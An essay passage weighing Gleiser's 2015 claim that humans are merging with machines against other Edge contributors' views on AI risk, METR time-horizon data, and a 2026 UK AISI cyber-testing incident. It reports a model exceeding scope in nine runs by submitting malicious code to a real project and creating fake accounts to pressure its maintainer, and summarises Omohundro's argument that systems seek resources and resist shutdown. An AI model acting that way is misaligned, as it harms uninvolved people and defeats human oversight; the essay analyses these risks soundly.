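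Unlike Otto's notebook, which does nothing while he is asleep, an AI agent can keep working through the night, and the model behind it can serve millions of other people at the same time. Whatever part the AI plays in one user's thinking, it also does a great deal outside that user's mind.

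## Other answers of 2015 and the danger from separate machines

Gleiser's essay leaves out machines that act alone, such as the AI agent that works through the night. Several other contributors in 2015 also believed that people and machines were merging, but disagreed about whether this was good. Others ignored this and asked what a machine with its own goals would do.

### Others who saw people and machines joining

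The answer closest to Gleiser's came from Roger Highfield of the Science Museum Group in Britain. Highfield (2015), in *Between Regular-I And AI*, objected to dividing humans and machines into "us and them", and wrote that "Millions of primitive cyborgs walk among us already". Most of his examples are people with implanted devices, such as pacemakers, cochlear implants and the deep-brain implants that relieve Parkinson's symptoms. These people are cyborgs in the strict sense, so his claim is easier to defend than one about commuters with phones. Like Kevin Kelly, he traced the combination of people and technology back to early humans' sticks and flints, and he concluded that smarter machines will enhance people's abilities. But sticks and flints do nothing without a user, so the history of tools is a poor guide to machines that can act on their own.

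The software artist Scott Draves (2015) drew a more interesting argument from evolution. When complex cells, multicellular organisms and brains appeared, he wrote, the older system survived and the new one worked with it. He therefore expected symbiosis where others predicted conflict. Brains are a convenient example, though, because a brain consists of cells and dies without them. Omohundro's answer included a less comforting example. He counted at least 27 species of humans, of which only ours survives. He used the example to praise cooperation, but it also shows that older systems do not always survive.

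In *Towards The Emergence Of Hybrid Human-Machine Chimeras*, the Caltech physicist Maria Spiropulu (2015) foresaw people with new machine abilities that enhance "all or most of their human capacities". She was less cheerful than Gleiser about the result. She wrote that thinking might become unnecessary for such people, and that she worried more about humans who stop thinking than about smart machines taking over.

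Andy Clark (2015), in *You Are What You Eat*, argued that a generally intelligent AI would have to learn from the words and pictures people leave online, and would therefore come to think in recognizably human ways. He did not use his extended mind thesis, which offers Gleiser his best support. He was right about what AI would learn from, since today's chatbots are trained on huge amounts of human text. He thought such machines might still turn on people in "all-too-familiar" ways, and hoped that treating them with respect and giving them freedom would prevent it.

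### Doubts that machines will think

Noga Arikha of the Warburg Institute in London partly agreed with Gleiser. Arikha (2015) wrote that people have handed much of their memory to Google and that their minds increasingly extend beyond their bodies. But she held that human thinking depends on a body, with its hormones and emotions, and on a social life. Machines have neither, so she expected them to keep evolving "according to our needs".

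The archaeologist Timothy Taylor called the thinking machine "a false turn". He expected important developments in thought to come from a symbiosis of biology and technology, as he believed they always had. Writing, for example, may have reduced the evolutionary pressure for a good memory. Bruce Parker, who has written a book on predicting tsunamis and storm surges, also expected advances to come from improving people, but through genetic engineering. He warned that parents who selected genes for intelligence might unknowingly select against compassion.

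The physicist Freeman Dyson answered in three sentences. He did not believe that thinking machines existed or were likely to exist in the foreseeable future. If he was wrong, "as I often am", his thoughts on the question were irrelevant, and if he was right, the question itself was irrelevant.

If Dyson was right, nobody needs to fear separate thinking machines, whether or not people have joined with devices. Arikha and Taylor do describe such a joining, but their reassurance also comes from what they think machines lack. A reader could agree with Arikha about emotions and still worry, because a machine without feelings can empty a bank account.

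The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a more technical doubt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, excerpted his answer and 31 others by computer scientists and software engineers in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. Brooks argued that when a program correctly labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, people wrongly assume it has the broad competence of a person who gives that label. He thought fears of runaway AI "not even remotely well grounded". His example was a fair warning against reading too much into one success in 2014, but it could not show how far the technology would get.

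### The case for fearing separate machines

The philosopher Nick Bostrom agreed that machines were very bad at thinking outside a few narrow domains. Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, expected them to overtake people one day, though nobody could predict the date with much confidence. He thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably be quicker than the step from the AI of 2015 to human level. He thought superintelligence could be the best or the worst thing in human history, and he wanted more research on how to control it.

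*The Value Loading Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives one reason why a very intelligent machine might do harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, began from the philosopher David Hume's observation that no description of how the world *is* tells anyone how it *ought* to be. Similarly, a machine's goals contain information that is not in its beliefs, so it can learn every fact about the world and still pursue a terrible goal. Somebody has to put the right goals in, and a mistake may not be visible at first. Suppose that engineers train an AI on examples of happy, smiling people. While the AI is weak, it makes people smile, and the method seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it fills the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces, which satisfy the goal it actually learned.

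Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in his Edge answer that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". He suggested that machines could learn human values by observing people. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee should learn that the owner likes coffee in the morning, but should not start wanting coffee itself. He did not think this would be easy, because people are inconsistent and weak-willed, but he saw reasons for optimism, including the huge record of human behavior and the money to be made from robots that people can live with. Two years later, Rockmore made a related point about the values that developers write into software.

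Omohundro explained why even a harmless-looking goal could cause trouble. A system can reach most goals more easily if it cannot be switched off, has more money and computing power, and has copied itself. A system that reasons well will therefore tend to seek these things unless its designers build in human values.

These arguments concern a machine's goals and how much power it has. None of them depends on how people relate to their own devices, so Gleiser could be right about every commuter without contradicting any of their premises.

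The founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, were calmer. In their joint answer they wrote that human-level AI was not imminent and would take a generation of talented researchers. They still wanted everyone to take safety very seriously, and they hoped, much as Gleiser did, that AI would make people collectively better at solving hard problems.

The psychologist Steven Pinker thought fears about AI were a waste of emotional energy. He argued that engineers would build safeguards into AI, as they do into table saws, and that progress was slow enough for people to correct mistakes. The physicist Anthony Aguirre also expected slow progress, giving general-purpose AI about a 1% chance of arriving within ten years and 10% within thirty. But he expected an early system to be, "in a word—insane", because it would lack the stability that evolution has given human minds.

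Aguirre was frustrated by people who say they expect X and so aren't worried about Y. He wrote that even 99% confidence in X is not enough when Y could end humanity. Gleiser reasons this way, with enhanced humans as X and dangerous separate machines as Y. His case is even weaker, because we could have both enhanced humans and dangerous separate machines.

### The danger of relying on machines

Nicholas Carr, who writes about technology, reposted his answer on his blog Rough Type. He did not expect machines to outthink people. His example of the danger was Knight Capital, then the largest trading firm on Wall Street, which switched on a new automated trading program on 1 August 2012. The program had a bug, which the firm's programmers took 45 minutes to find and fix. By then the program had made more than four million deals worth $7 billion, or about 1,500 deals a second. The firm nearly went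 bankrupt.

Knight's staff were surely transhuman by Gleiser's standard, since they could hardly have done their jobs without computers, but this didn't help them. The program was dangerous because it acted alone and faster than its owners could follow, though it was not intelligent in any interesting sense.

Daniel Dennett also saw the danger in machines that are less capable than people believe. In *The Singularity*, Dennett (2015) compared the fear of an AI takeover to an urban legend, and argued that it distracts people from a gradual surrender of control. Each step makes sense when people take it. Nobody should do long sums by hand when a calculator is available, and a doctor who overrules a diagnostic system with a better record than any human is "asking for a malpractice suit".

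Dennett saw nothing wrong with handing the drudgery of thought to machines, as long as people kept their own skills and did not overestimate how much the machines understood. The colonoscopy studies suggest that keeping those skills can be hard, though the experienced Norwegian doctors seem to have managed it.

The biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch feared a "catastrophic system failure" caused by many small bugs in connected systems to which people had lazily ceded responsibility. John Markoff, then a technology reporter at *The New York Times*, drew a parallel with the Romans in *Our Masters, Slaves or Partners?* (2015), writing that they let their Greek slaves think for them until those in power could no longer think independently.

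These answers raise a different problem for Gleiser than Bostrom's does. If Dennett is right, joining with machines contributes to the danger, because people who depend on a system are reluctant to switch it off and less able to manage without it.

### A programmer's morning and afternoon

A programmer might spend the morning with an AI that suggests the next few lines of code. She reads each suggestion, keeps some and rewrites others. Nothing enters the program without her approval, so it is reasonable to say that the AI is extending her thinking. After lunch she asks the same AI to find a fault that customers have complained about for months, repair it and test the repair. She lets it use her accounts and goes to a meeting. While she is away, it may read thousands of files, install software, contact other companies' systems and take a shortcut that she would have forbidden.

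She carries the same phone and relies on the same tools after lunch, so she is as much a cyborg as she was in the morning. But in the morning she can stop each step before it happens, while in the afternoon she may discover a mistake only when it is too late to undo. People can be joined to machines while other machines, or even the same ones, act alone. And someone who owns no devices can still be hit by a driverless car.

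A defender of the extended mind might say that the AI is part of the programmer all day, but that wouldn't reduce the risk, including the risk to strangers whose systems the AI may damage. Part of her mind would then be doing things in the afternoon that she doesn't know about and can't stop.

Two computer scientists in MIRI's collection tied the danger to what people allow machines to do. Joshua Bongard wrote that it would be proportional to "how much leeway we give them" in pursuing the goals people set. Thomas Dietterich thought that, with an AI that designs better AIs, the dangerous step was giving the new systems autonomy and resources. He argued that limiting those resources is easy in practice and that engineers do it every day when they test things.

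The afternoon jobs have grown much longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task by how long a skilled human needs for it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that can be checked.

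A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean that anyone can safely leave it alone for 27 hours. The estimates are also uncertain. On METR's earlier set of tasks, one model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Still, the trend counts against Pinker's argument that slow progress will leave time to correct mistakes.

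One example of what can go wrong is a 2026 cybersecurity exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

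The nine runs don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the testers had deliberately left internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and their results are more worrying. In its reasoning, the model often treated its targets as simulated and gave invalid grounds for doing so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

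Dietterich was right that the limits are easy to set, since AISI has stopped leaving internet access on by default. But people have to decide to set them, and in this case experts in AI safety had not done so. The maintainer took no part in the test and was not using the model, so the testers could not have protected that person by merging with their own computers.

### Could enhanced humans keep pace?

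Gleiser could have made a better defense by arguing that people with AI may grow more capable as fast as AI does. A person can always match an AI by letting it do the work, and can beat it by stepping in where human judgment is better. If so, an enhanced human will never fall behind, and people who want to supervise machines will have machines to help them.

METR's November results offer some support for this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, models remain weaker where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A skilled person therefore still has something to add, at least for now.

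Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, gave another reason for hope in MIRI's collection. He objected to treating intelligence as a single superpower. He had spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he was fairly sure that a machine thinking a thousand times faster would not have found one either. If he is right, people may not need to match machines in everything. But the model in AISI's test targeted a stranger's project without being a superintelligence.

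The defense fails because "letting it do the work" means leaving the AI alone, as the programmer does after lunch, and she then has a separate machine to worry about. She could check every step, but then she would work at human speed. To do that, Knight Capital's programmers would have had to review 1,500 deals a second. Using a second AI to check the first may well be sensible, but she would then have to trust the second one.

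In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that brain implants were a promising route, though Gleiser's remark about intelligence inside the brain might suggest that changes inside the head could remove the bottleneck. Surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and healthy people can get most of the same benefits by using a computer outside the body with their eyes and hands. Bostrom also argued that sending more data into the brain would do little good unless the parts that interpret it improved as well. His preference for outside devices fits Gleiser's phones and laptops, but the limit on understanding does not, since the programmer could receive a full record of the AI's afternoon in a second and still need days to understand it.

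Parker's genetic route is slower still, because children with better genes would take about twenty years to grow up. If Bostrom was right that the last step to superintelligence will be quick, people may have little time to improve themselves once it begins.

Gleiser's closing lines make more sense as advice. Engineers could build AI mainly to work with people, and keep fewer systems that act alone. Markoff wanted designers to aim for something like a musical accompanist, who follows the player. This would reduce the danger by limiting what machines do alone, and people could choose those limits whether or not they think of themselves as cyborgs.

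It would also be hard to sustain. Omohundro expected military and economic arms races to push developers into deploying systems too soon. MIRI notes that the AI researcher Joscha Bach predicted that large companies and governments would have to use generally intelligent machines or risk extinction. A company under such pressure will let its AIs work alone whenever this is cheaper than paying a programmer to read every line.
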